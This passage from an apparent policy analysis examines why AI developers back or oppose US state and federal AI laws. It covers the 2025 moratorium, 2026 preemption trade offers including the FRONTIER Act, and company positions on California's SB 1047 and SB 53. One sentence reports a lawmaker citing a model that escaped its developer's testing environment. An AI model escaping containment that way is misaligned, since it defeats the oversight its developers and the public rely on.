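The federal floor is slightly worse for the developer than no federal law, because it adds duties in the one case where the states do nothing. The developer is better off accepting those duties if they override state laws. So if a company supports a national law for this reason, it does so to get the preemption clause.

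In 2025 the industry came close to getting state AI laws preempted without accepting federal rules in return. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, and the bill passed the House by one vote. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, was a leading supporter of the moratorium, though he had said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing". The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

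Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, describes reports that House leaders were considering adding it to the annual defence bill. President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" and in December issued an executive order aimed at a national framework. But preemption still needs votes from both parties, as Jung (2026) points out in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

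### How the trade would work

One way to get those votes is to offer legislators something else they want. Suppose 60 of 100 senators must agree, and the senators fall into three groups. The table shows how much each group likes or dislikes each measure, and a senator votes for anything with a positive total.

| Senators | Preemption alone | Narrow harm law alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
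| 45 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| 20 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| 35 | −4 | +1 | −3 |
| **Votes in favour** | **45** | **55** | **65** |

The two measures can pass only as a package. The 20 senators in the middle row dislike overriding the states, but they care more about protecting children or singers. A company can help by lobbying for the package, or by agreeing to stop opposing the narrow law if preemption comes with it.

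Preemptive accommodation needs no such agreement, but it has to reduce demand for a strict rule. A trade can succeed even if that demand is unchanged, because states lose the power to pass frontier-model rules. The narrow law only has to satisfy the legislators whose votes are needed to pass the package.

But this trade works only while the narrow law is blocked. If the 45 senators came to accept it, it would pass on its own, and the 20 would have no reason to agree to preemption. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was already law when the Senate voted on the moratorium, so nobody could have offered it in exchange. A company that hoped to trade its support for a narrow law should have withheld that support, but YouTube and OpenAI had endorsed the NO FAKES Act in April 2025.

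Something like a trade was offered just before the moratorium's defeat, but it failed. Senator Marsha Blackburn had asked the Republican leader to remove the moratorium. A revised text then cut the ban to five years and tried to exempt state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's names, voices and likenesses. The offer was to spare narrow laws rather than pass new ones. Obsolete, citing the Institute for Law & AI, argued that the exemptions wouldn't have protected those laws.

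### The offers of 2026

A more explicit version appeared in June 2026. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a report by Axios, says the White House was negotiating with senators over a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass the NO FAKES Act, an age-verification requirement and the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to protect minors on online platforms. Blackburn was now leading the drafting. Free-speech groups objected.

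This is the exchange the theory describes, but politicians negotiated it. The White House already wanted preemption and Blackburn already wanted the NO FAKES Act, so each had a reason to deal even if no company had asked. The offer shows that the White House thought narrow laws could win votes for preemption, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI or YouTube had endorsed the NO FAKES Act for that purpose.

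A rival offer came from the House the same month. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill with preemption before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan said she was motivated by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with striking hacking abilities. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would have left alone laws on how people use or deploy AI.

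In exchange, the draft offered mostly frontier regulation. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits and hire licensed organisations to check whether they were reducing catastrophic risk enough. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and preempt others, including a California law on disclosing training data and part of a law on watermarking, which voluntary standards would have replaced. Roll Call noted that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it, and the law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought that the preemption clause could override all three frontier laws.

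Critics focused on the clause. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned a floor into a "federal ceiling". His group bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose preemption. A leading House Democrat also undercut the plan, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

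On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft's main frontier provisions in H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas of catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and apply general laws that don't target developers. They would therefore keep most of their narrow harm laws but lose most of their frontier-model rules. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the preemption clause's targets.

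The new clause covers less than the one in June, but it may last longer, because neither the clause nor the summary gives an expiry date. It could also leave a gap between state and federal requirements, because developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

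The federal rules attached to preemption had also become stricter. The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits for developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenues above $50 million. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use, and a developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. No state frontier law goes that far. For a developer that expected the states to go no further than SB 315, the federal rules might well be more burdensome than the state laws they replaced.

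In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a similar bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report based on aides and a lobbyist, the bill would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-month, so it was impossible to tell how much authority over AI the states would lose.

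| Proposal | What states would lose | What Congress would pass in return | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House package, June | AI regulation, for three years | Kids Online Safety Act, NO FAKES Act, age verification | Not law |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Frontier duties, audits and verification, along with measures on jobs and cybersecurity | Frontier part reworked as the FRONTIER Act |
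| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reports | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | Not law; last recorded step was referral to committee |
| Senate draft, September | State AI laws, to an unknown extent | Duty to prevent catastrophes; power to block models | Not law |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral on the day of introduction. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Senator John Kennedy said that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably in the weeks after them. After the elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) noted that any bill would have to survive the veto of a president who preferred light regulation. On 1 December, *Voters want rules for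 AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) still argued that Democrats couldn't wait until 2028. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Over the summer, frontier duties replaced narrow laws as the main concession offered in exchange for preemption. Politicians probably found that child-safety and deepfake bills couldn't win enough votes from people worried about dangerous models. The dangers had also become more vivid. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, supported the FRONTIER Act by pointing to a model that had just escaped its developer's testing environment (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

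### What companies asked for

Companies stated their terms most clearly in early 2025, when the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan. Obsolete compared their submissions.

| Organisation | Position on preemption in early 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Override state laws, with a "purely voluntary" national framework |
| Google | Override state laws, with a unified national framework for frontier models |
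| Meta | Override state laws that conflict with the administration's agenda |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Override state restrictions on model development |
| TechNet | A moratorium on state frontier-model laws until national standards exist |
| Amazon | Complained of a patchwork but did not explicitly ask for preemption |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | Did not mention it |

As Obsolete describes these requests, none included an offer to accept a narrow harm law in return. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz wanted to stop states from regulating AI, with developers giving up almost nothing in return. An anonymous lobbyist told Obsolete that the larger companies all wanted the moratorium too, but feared that asking for it openly would look greedy. This is one person's opinion, though the Financial Times also reported that a lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was pushing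 for the moratorium. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed it as "far too blunt an instrument" because it would have stopped states from acting without putting a national policy in place.

OpenAI's terms had changed by September 2026, when Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national rules. If OpenAI was bargaining, it had raised its offer after a version that conceded less lost 99 to 1. But it had also had a serious security incident in July, so the timing doesn't show which prompted the change. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman met Cruz on 29 July, but a meeting isn't evidence of what either man proposed.

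Anthropic went further and wrote its own federal bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI safety advocates, normally the company's allies, complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Like the carmakers of the 1960s, Anthropic wanted a national law and tried to influence its contents.

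### Reverse federalism

Lehane uses "reverse federalism" to describe a different route to national rules, in which several states pass similar laws and these become a national baseline without action by Congress. OpenAI could point to progress on this route. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that followed industry practice had become law. It suggested that the modest laws could serve as a model for a federal one.

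Reverse federalism fits the theory that companies go to Congress to escape the states, but as a second choice. A company that wants uniform rules can get them from Congress or from states that copy each other's laws. After Congress refused to override the states, copying was the only route still open.

Reverse federalism is a poor substitute for a federal ceiling on state rules, however, because a state can copy its neighbour's law and add requirements, as Illinois did with audits. A company that mainly feared stricter rules would accept reverse federalism while it had to, and keep funding efforts to win preemption.

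Some of the political spending fits this. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports heavy spending by super PACs that want a national framework to override state AI laws. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The backers of these groups include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta had earlier put tens of millions of dollars into American Edge, a lobbying group that bought advertisements supporting the 2025 moratorium.

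Brockman's donations are his own, and OpenAI may not share its president's political views. They are still decent evidence of what one of its most senior people would choose if Congress were willing. Stan argues that OpenAI's positions are consistent because it cares less about where the rules come from than about "who holds the pen". That seems mostly right, but the explanation is too broad, since almost any lobbying would fit it.

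OpenAI's request that California strengthen SB 53 is harder to explain as a second choice. A company waiting for Congress to limit how strict state laws can be has little reason to make them stricter in the meantime. OpenAI might have hoped that a tougher California law would push its rivals to ask Congress for a national one, the process DeShazo and Freeman described, but no evidence shows that it planned this. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI wanted these particular rules, either because of its July incident or because its competitors would have to follow them too.

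### If Congress removed the clause

The theory predicts that companies backing a law in exchange for preemption will support it less if the preemption clause is removed. In the example with floors and ceilings, support should disappear, because a floor alone leaves the developer worse off than no federal law. This prediction can distinguish a trade from other explanations. A company practising preemptive accommodation, for instance, might keep supporting the law without the clause, since a mild federal rule could still make stricter ones seem unnecessary.

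The record mostly counts against the idea that companies backed the narrow laws in exchange for federal preemption. OpenAI, IBM and YouTube supported the NO FAKES Act more than a year before Axios reported the White House package, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, a state law that could not override any other state's rules. Companies may have hoped that goodwill from these endorsements would help them in Congress later, but that hope is much vaguer than a trade.

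The change from the June draft to the FRONTIER Act offers a partial test for the federal frontier bills, because the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the draft because of preemption but supported the new bill, as Trahan's office announced in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Developers who wanted broad preemption should have become less supportive. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, also from Trahan's office, quotes researchers, safety advocates and groups that promote independent verification, but nobody from an AI developer.

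The theory predicts this, but it is weak evidence. A congressional office chooses whom to quote, and the bill's emergency powers gave developers a separate reason to stay quiet. A better test would be a bill with the FRONTIER Act's duties and no preemption clause. It would probably have trouble winning the president's signature, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have to decide whether to endorse federal rules that let states add their own.

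## Where the theories make different predictions

Removing a preemption clause is a useful test because it changes only one feature of a bill. The familiar pattern of a developer endorsing a law against deepfakes but opposing a frontier-model rule is much less useful, because every theory considered so far can explain it.

According to cost incidence, the developer endorses the deepfake law because it costs the company little. Managers who sincerely agree with that law may think deepfakes do proven harm while catastrophes are speculative. A developer practising preemptive accommodation hopes the deepfake law will satisfy legislators who might otherwise pass the frontier rule. A developer that wants weak regulation, the corrosive form of capture, accepts the deepfake law because it is hardly affected by it, and fights the frontier rule, which would affect it more. A developer that wants to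 trade can offer to support the deepfake law in exchange for preemption, and oppose state frontier rules in the meantime. Raising rivals' costs requires the most added assumptions to explain these positions. The developer would have to run a large platform that gains when smaller ones pay to remove images, and the frontier rule would have to exempt so many competitors that it put the developer at a disadvantage.

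The theories are observationally equivalent here, so this pattern can't show which, if any, is better. Broockman describes the same difficulty with Medicare. Every theory predicted that business groups would express support for some programme after the November 1964 election. The theories differed on what those groups would have said a few months earlier, when they could still hope to stop it.

Karl Schlotterbeck of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress in January 1964 that "we do not need social security medicine". In May 1965 he said the Chamber agreed that some retired people had trouble paying for care. On its own, the later statement could have reflected a sincere change of mind or a reluctant acceptance of defeat. The two statements together suggest reluctant acceptance, because Congress had changed in those 16 months while old people's medical bills had not changed much.

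### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a large developer supports a mild frontier-model bill in Congress. The bill covers developers of every size and overrides state laws, and an agency with many ties to the industry would enforce it. A stricter bill is also before Congress. The table gives each theory's prediction if one of these facts changes and the others stay the same. If enforcement moves to another agency, the new agency has the same powers but fewer ties to the industry.

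| Theory | The stricter bill dies | Small developers become exempt | Congress drops the preemption clause | Enforcement moves to another body | The law passes and rule-making begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost incidence | No change | No change | Less support if state laws are expensive | No change | Asks for cheaper rules |
| Sincere agreement | No change | No change, unless small developers pose the same danger | Little change | No change if the new body is competent | Accepts useful rules, even costly ones |
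| Preemptive accommodation | Support fades | No change | Support continues if the law might still satisfy the states | No change | Argues that the law is enough and resists additions |
| Raising rivals' costs | No change | Resists the exemption | Little change, unless state laws burden rivals more | Prefers whichever body is tougher on rivals | Asks for rules that rivals will struggle to meet |
| Capture | Tries to weaken the mild bill too | Resists if it wanted a barrier to entry | Less support, as it must now influence the states as well | Resists the move | Works harder than before on standards, auditors and budgets |
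| Trade for preemption | No change while states can pass strict laws | No change | Support collapses | Little change | Defends the preemption clause and cares less about the rest |

These predictions describe tendencies, and a company can have several motives at once. They also depend on defining each theory narrowly. If "cost" includes sales lost to exempt competitors, cost incidence and raising rivals' costs make the same prediction about exemptions, so the test can't distinguish them. The same test works for a narrow harm law, with small platforms in place of small developers.

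### When the threat goes away

Accommodation and sincere agreement make the most clearly different predictions when the stricter bill fails. A company that backed the mild bill only to head off the strict one no longer has a reason to support it, whereas a company that thinks the mild bill is a good law still does. The first company may reduce its support quietly. Withdrawing an endorsement is embarrassing, so it is more likely to stop lobbying for the bill or start objecting to its definitions.

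If the bill that fails is a strict state bill, preemption becomes less valuable, so the trade theory would also predict fading support. Legislators often reintroduce failed bills, so a company may still worry after one defeat. A lasting change, such as an election that puts opponents of regulation in charge, is a better test.

Scholars have argued over how this test applies to the 2009 bill for tradable emission permits. Companies from the oil and gas, coal, car and electricity industries had formed a coalition, USCAP, to lobby for a permit system. Grumbach (2015) concluded in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists* that industry mainly mobilised to keep things as they were, and joined the coalition to shape a law that might be inevitable. The bill passed the House by 219 to 212, but the Senate version died in 2010 without a vote. If Grumbach was right, corporate support should have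 faded after that.

Corporate support for climate regulation grew instead, according to *A Snowball's Chance in Hell?* (2018), a Cambridge University Press blog post by a scholar who had earlier argued that companies were becoming real supporters of such regulation. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, businesses representing $6.2 trillion of the economy signed a letter called "We Are Still In". ExxonMobil's chief executive wrote to Trump personally to recommend staying.

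This is a sensible way to test Grumbach's claim, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The post doesn't trace what each member of the coalition did after 2010, so it could have missed old supporters leaving as new ones joined. Supporting the Paris Agreement also cost companies less than supporting the permit system, because the agreement didn't charge them for their emissions. In Vormedal and Meckling's histories of individual companies, American Electric Power turned against regulation, while Dominion continued to support it.

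The post suggests that oil companies such as ExxonMobil could welcome a price on carbon because it would make coal uncompetitive with natural gas, in which they had invested heavily. Continued support for a policy after a threat has passed is therefore evidence against accommodation, but the company may just as easily want to raise its rivals' costs as sincerely agree with the policy.

### When competitors get an exemption

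A company's response to a proposed exemption for its competitors can help show why it supports a law. If it supports the law because it burdens competitors, it should resist the exemption, especially if the exempt companies could take many of its customers. If it supports the law as accommodation, to head off a stricter one, that motive gives it no reason to resist, because the law would still serve that purpose about as well and might even be easier to pass with the exemption.

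A sincere supporter might also resist exempting small developers if it thought their models could cause the same catastrophe as a large developer's. A subsidy would be a cleaner test: legislators could keep small developers in the law and pay for their audits. A sincere supporter should like this, because every dangerous model would still get checked. If a company backed the law to burden its competitors, it should be disappointed, because the audits would no longer cost its competitors anything.

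Companies may want to burden competitors in one area and not in another. *Bringing Power Back In*, Paster's review of research on what businesses want from government, describes a study in which British businesses favoured stricter European takeover rules as a way to constrain firms in other countries. The study found no such motive in their position on works councils, which represent employees in a company's decisions. So a developer's reaction to an exemption in a bill on audits may reveal little about why it supports a bill on chatbots.

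### Bargains, enforcers and rule-making

The preemption clause is the AI version of what Paster calls a "package deal", in which business groups have made concessions on social policy to get free trade or a wage policy they wanted.

A company that drops its support when such a deal falls through may not have liked the deal. Broockman gives the example of pharmaceutical companies that backed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, in return for concessions. Many of them seem to have preferred no law at all to the law with those concessions. If a developer drops its support for a frontier bill when Congress removes the preemption clause, the clause mattered to the developer, but it may have wanted the whole package or merely thought it better than what Congress would otherwise pass.

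Capture and cost incidence make different predictions when lawmakers propose moving enforcement to a new body that would impose the same fines and paperwork. Cost incidence predicts that a developer won't fight the move, because its costs wouldn't change. Capture predicts that it will if it expected favorable treatment from the old body. A developer that fights the move presumably expected some benefit from the old body, but that might only have been competence, since an agency that understands AI will make fewer mistakes. Opposition would be stronger evidence of capture if the new body had better engineers.

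Support is hardest to interpret once a law is in force. Hacker and Pierson list several reasons businesses might come to support a law they opposed. They may see no hope of repealing it, they may have won changes while officials were implementing it, or they may have changed their minds. The companies the law hurt may also have closed, which would raise average support even if no company had changed its position. With so few frontier developers, a single closure or merger could have that effect.

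Support can also reverse as rules tighten. *Who opposes climate regulation?* (2018), a study of what businesses thought of the European emissions trading scheme, argues that support for a gradual policy may rise at first, before opposition emerges as the policy gets stricter. A developer might praise a transparency law for years, then turn against it when officials ask for more than a published document. Cost incidence predicts this reversal. Accommodation does too, because under that theory the company meant to concede only the mild version. A sincere supporter would object only to additions it thought useless or harmful.

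### Impatient investors

A company's owners may also affect its position, because a rule can cost money now and pay off years later. Suppose an audit programme would cost a developer $50 million this year and win it $100 million of extra business in five years. A company that discounts future money by 10 per cent a year values that business at about $62 million today, which is more than the programme costs, while one that discounts it by 20 per cent values it at about $40 million and would rather not have the rule.

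*Fighting the Future* (Finnegan and Meckling, 2026) tested whether impatient investors make companies oppose climate policy. The study compared American companies in polluting industries that had different kinds of owners, using data from 2012 to 2020. Its sample combined 744 companies that had made political donations with a random sample of 11,881 that had not. It measured opposition as the percentage of a company's donations to the two main parties that went to Republicans, and scored a year without donations as 0. Most companies gave nothing, so the average score was only 1.19.

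| Ownership or payouts | Associated difference in the opposition score |
|---|---|
| The company is listed on a stock market | 0.90 higher |
| One shareholder owns more than 25% of the company | About 1 lower |
| Actively managed funds own 22.5 percentage points more of it | About 1.1 higher |
| BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together own 7.5 percentage points more of it | About 0.9 higher |
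| It pays shareholders 2.2 percentage points more of its assets in a year | 0.7 higher |

Each increase in the last three rows is one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ. Actively managed funds choose which shares to hold and are under pressure to show good results every quarter. The results suggest that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street aren't patient owners, though some scholars had expected them to be because they mostly run funds that follow a stock index and can't simply sell a disappointing company.

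These differences are large compared with an average of 1.19. But the results for funds cover only listed companies, whose own average may well be higher, so this comparison may exaggerate them. Because donations to Republicans can also reflect a company's views on tax or other issues, Finnegan and Meckling repeated the analysis with two other measures, lobbying spending and membership of coalitions against climate policy, and reached the same conclusions.

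Finnegan and Meckling acknowledge that their study shows correlations. They matched listed and private companies on size, industry, state and year, and calculated that even an unmeasured factor five times as strong as company size would not overturn the result for stock-market listing. On one measure, though, a factor about as strong as size could overturn the results for large shareholders and actively managed funds. Ownership mattered little in fossil fuel industries, perhaps because managers there saw climate policy as a threat to the whole business.

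If the study's findings apply to AI, a developer should become more likely to oppose frontier-model rules after it goes public, because the costs of such rules arrive at once while the benefits, such as customers' trust or an avoided disaster, arrive later if at all. Its position on a deepfake law that costs it almost nothing should stay the same. The shift should be smaller if one patient owner keeps a large stake, because large shareholders were associated with a difference more than ten times as big at listed companies as at private ones. The study did not measure cases where a founder owns much less than a quarter of a company but keeps control through shares with extra votes.

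This prediction goes beyond the evidence. Ownership hardly changed at most of the companies in the data, so the study mostly compares different companies and doesn't show what happens when one company goes public. Private AI developers also aren't necessarily patient, since they need money from investors who may expect very fast growth. A stock-market listing could also make another test harder to interpret. If support for a mild law faded soon after a developer went public, the cause might be its new shareholders rather than a weaker threat of regulation.

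### How much one observation is worth

Suppose sincere agreement and accommodation initially seem equally likely to explain a developer's support for a mild law. The stricter bill then dies, and the developer keeps lobbying for the mild one. Suppose the probability of continued lobbying was 0.6 if the developer sincerely agreed with the law and 0.2 if it was only accommodating. Multiplying each by the starting probability of 0.5 gives 0.3 and 0.1. Sincere agreement accounts for 0.3 of the total 0.4, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

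The same arithmetic shows why the original pattern, endorsing a deepfake law and opposing a frontier rule, is weak evidence. If the pattern had a probability of 0.8 under sincere agreement and 0.7 under accommodation, seeing it would raise the probability of sincere agreement only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

Leaving out a theory can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The theory of raising rivals' costs also predicts that support will outlast the threat, so the probability of continued support under that theory might also be 0.6. If all three theories start out equally likely, sincere agreement and raising rivals' costs each rise to about 43 per cent, and accommodation falls to 14 per cent. The developer's continued support makes accommodation less plausible but doesn't favour either of the other two theories over the other.

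These inputs are judgements, and careful people could choose different ones. Writing them down before looking up what the company did makes it harder to decide afterwards that one's favourite theory predicted it.

If the developer passed another independent test of the same strength, the probability of sincere agreement in the two-theory example would rise from 75 to 90 per cent. Passing a third would raise it to about 96 per cent. But a developer's endorsements of similar bills in three states are not three independent tests. The same few people probably decided all three positions, perhaps from the same memo, and legislators often copy each other's text. A company would also look foolish if it supported one version and opposed a nearly identical one.

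A developer that has endorsed a California bill will probably endorse an Illinois copy whatever its motives. If the Illinois endorsement is 95 per cent likely under sincere agreement and 90 per cent likely under accommodation, it raises the probability of sincere agreement only from 75 to 76 per cent. A developer's positions on two bills are more informative if the bills differ in a feature for which the theories predict different responses, such as an exemption for small developers.

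A company's dealings with other companies also connect its positions on different bills. Like some of the oil companies that Drahos studied, a developer might oppose a bill it likes because it needs its trade association's help on another issue, such as copyright. For the same reason, opposition from five members of one association is much weaker evidence that the companies dislike a bill than opposition from five unconnected companies.

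### The records a test would need

To test the theories properly, a researcher would need a record of when each company took each position, its requests for amendments, its lobbying disclosures, the positions of its trade associations, and a list of the bills on which it stayed silent.

Each position should be listed with the version of the bill it refers to, because the text a company endorses in August may differ from the one it opposed in April. *What types of social policies does business want?* shows that this kind of record is possible. It analysed 370 press releases issued by four German employer associations between 2002 and 2017, and found that their positions converged towards the end of that period.

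The record should also include the audience for each statement. Broockman found that Wilbur Mills, the congressman who put together the Medicare law, told groups of older people before it passed that a programme like it was needed. After it passed, he gave speeches to local chambers of commerce in which he claimed credit for many other laws but not for Medicare. AI companies may also describe a bill differently to legislators and to investors.

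Who proposes a policy first is not a reliable guide to who wants it. The sociologist Walter Korpi suggested assuming that the first proposer wants the policy, but Medicare's opponents proposed the plans that became Medicare Part B and Medicaid. A developer that drafts a bill on frontier AI may likewise be trying to replace a stricter one.

Requests for amendments are probably the most revealing records, because they show which part of a bill a company cares about. Paster cites research showing that German employers consistently pressed for rules that pushed the unemployed to take jobs outside their training. This counts against some scholars' view that employers backed unemployment insurance because it encouraged workers to learn specialised skills, since such employers should have wanted unemployed specialists to be able to wait for suitable work. Similarly, if an AI company asked for a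 cheaper audit, that would suggest it was concerned about its own costs. A request that the law cover more competitors would suggest that the company wanted to raise its rivals' costs.

Federal lobbying disclosures don't show which side a company took, so Finnegan and Meckling preferred donations. The disclosures can still help show when a company lobbied on a bill. If a company stopped reporting work on a mild bill soon after the strict one died, that would fit accommodation, although the company might also have stopped because the mild bill was certain to pass.

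Similar caution applies to trade associations' positions, since an association may not speak for all its members. Drahos treats a company that stays silent as taking its association's position, whether or not it privately agrees. This approach is reasonable for oil companies' positions on methane rules, but an AI company may belong to several associations that disagree, or may say nothing because the bill would hardly affect it.

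Studies that ignore a company's silence can overstate its support for regulation. Suppose a developer endorsed 8 of the 10 bills it commented on and said nothing about another 40 that would have applied to it. Its endorsement rate is 80% if those 40 bills are left out and 16% if they are included. Researchers should therefore list the bills that would have affected a company before looking for what it said about them.

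## Company positions on frontier rules, 2024 to 2026

On 21 August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a letter about SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier-model rule. They disagreed, even though they had read the same version of the bill and it would have put the same duties on both companies, which makes this an unusually clean comparison for AI policy. Over the next two years, the large developers took written positions on several more frontier rules, enough to test most of the theories, though some only weakly.

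### SB 1047

McKay's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill* reports that SB 1047 would have made developers of AI systems costing more than $100 million to develop test them for catastrophic risks before release. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* adds that developers would have had to be able to shut a system down, take "reasonable care" that it didn't cause a catastrophe, and send the state attorney general a statement of compliance. Companies that failed to do so would have risked lawsuits and civil penalties.

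Legislators softened the bill that summer, partly at Anthropic's request. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, Anthropic asked them, in return for its support, to remove civil penalties for violations that caused neither harm nor an imminent risk, scrap a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division, and drop a rule requiring cloud companies to identify customers who buy large amounts of computing power.

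An Assembly committee passed an amended version on 15 August. In its letter to Newsom six days later, Anthropic (2024) placed the new text halfway between the original bill and the one it had suggested. The amendments removed the agency and greatly reduced what the state could do before any harm occurred, but kept mandatory audits and the rule for cloud companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said the company was not certain.

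OpenAI (2024) opposed the same bill. Jason Kwon told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that frontier models affect national security and that only federal agencies have the expertise to regulate them. He also warned that companies and engineers might leave California. He wrote that states could help with "targeted AI policies" on problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. OpenAI thus justified both its support for narrow laws and its opposition to state frontier rules with a principle about which level of government should regulate what.

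Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill" and had already promised to run the safety tests it required (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). He was nearly right, though Kwon did object to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board. Kwon didn't call any of the duties too expensive or impossible to meet, but that omission proves little about OpenAI's motives, since a company worried about costs would probably still prefer to talk about national security.

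Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported: one to give the federal AI safety institute the backing of Congress, one to share research resources more widely, and one to fund AI education. As he described them, none would have imposed a duty on developers. Leaving the regulation of frontier models to Congress therefore meant, in practice, having no binding rule for the time being. OpenAI's rivals could foresee this, since Amodei wrote in his letter that he doubted Congress would act in time.

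Meta objected on different grounds. In a letter quoted in Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta executive Rob Sherman complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Meta let anyone download its models, and a developer can't take a model back once people have copies. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports critics' fear that the added liability would discourage companies like Meta from releasing models this way. Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern, according to ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) because it thought the requirements were premature.

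Cost incidence correctly predicts Meta's position, since the bill would have cost Meta more than it cost developers that don't release their model weights. It explains the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions less well, because the two companies had similar businesses and faced similar costs.

The theory of raising rivals' costs could explain Anthropic's position, but it doesn't explain why Google and OpenAI didn't support the bill. Amodei thought the bill's main benefit was that every covered developer would have to adopt a safety plan and be honest about it. Anthropic already had a plan, while some competitors had none and others had been vague about theirs. Amodei also noted that Google and OpenAI had adopted plans similar to Anthropic's. That gave them the same advantage, so the theory predicts that they would support the bill too.

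Sincere agreement explains the difference better. Amodei thought people might be able to use AI for serious attacks within one to three years, and he called the burden of the amended bill "feasible" in light of that danger. A manager who thought the danger was further away could have opposed the same bill. But this explanation fits almost any disagreement, so it needs support from what the companies did later.

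OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill within a week of the amendments, and the Chamber followed a day later, even though the amendments had made the bill cheaper to comply with. If cost was driving opposition, it should have softened. Compliance may still have been too expensive, but the timing fits Meckling's account of opposition better, since the bill was close to passing and the governor could still stop it. Kwon sent Newsom a copy of his letter, which mentioned that members of Congress had already urged a veto.

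### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) describes it as tailored to win the governor's support, and according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), it reflected the findings of a report that Newsom had called for. The new bill dropped the mandatory audits and mostly required disclosure. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, developers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The full set of duties applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

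SB 53 was cheaper for developers than SB 1047 and more likely to become law. Cost incidence and hedging both predict that OpenAI would move towards support, or at least go quiet, but it lobbied against the bill.

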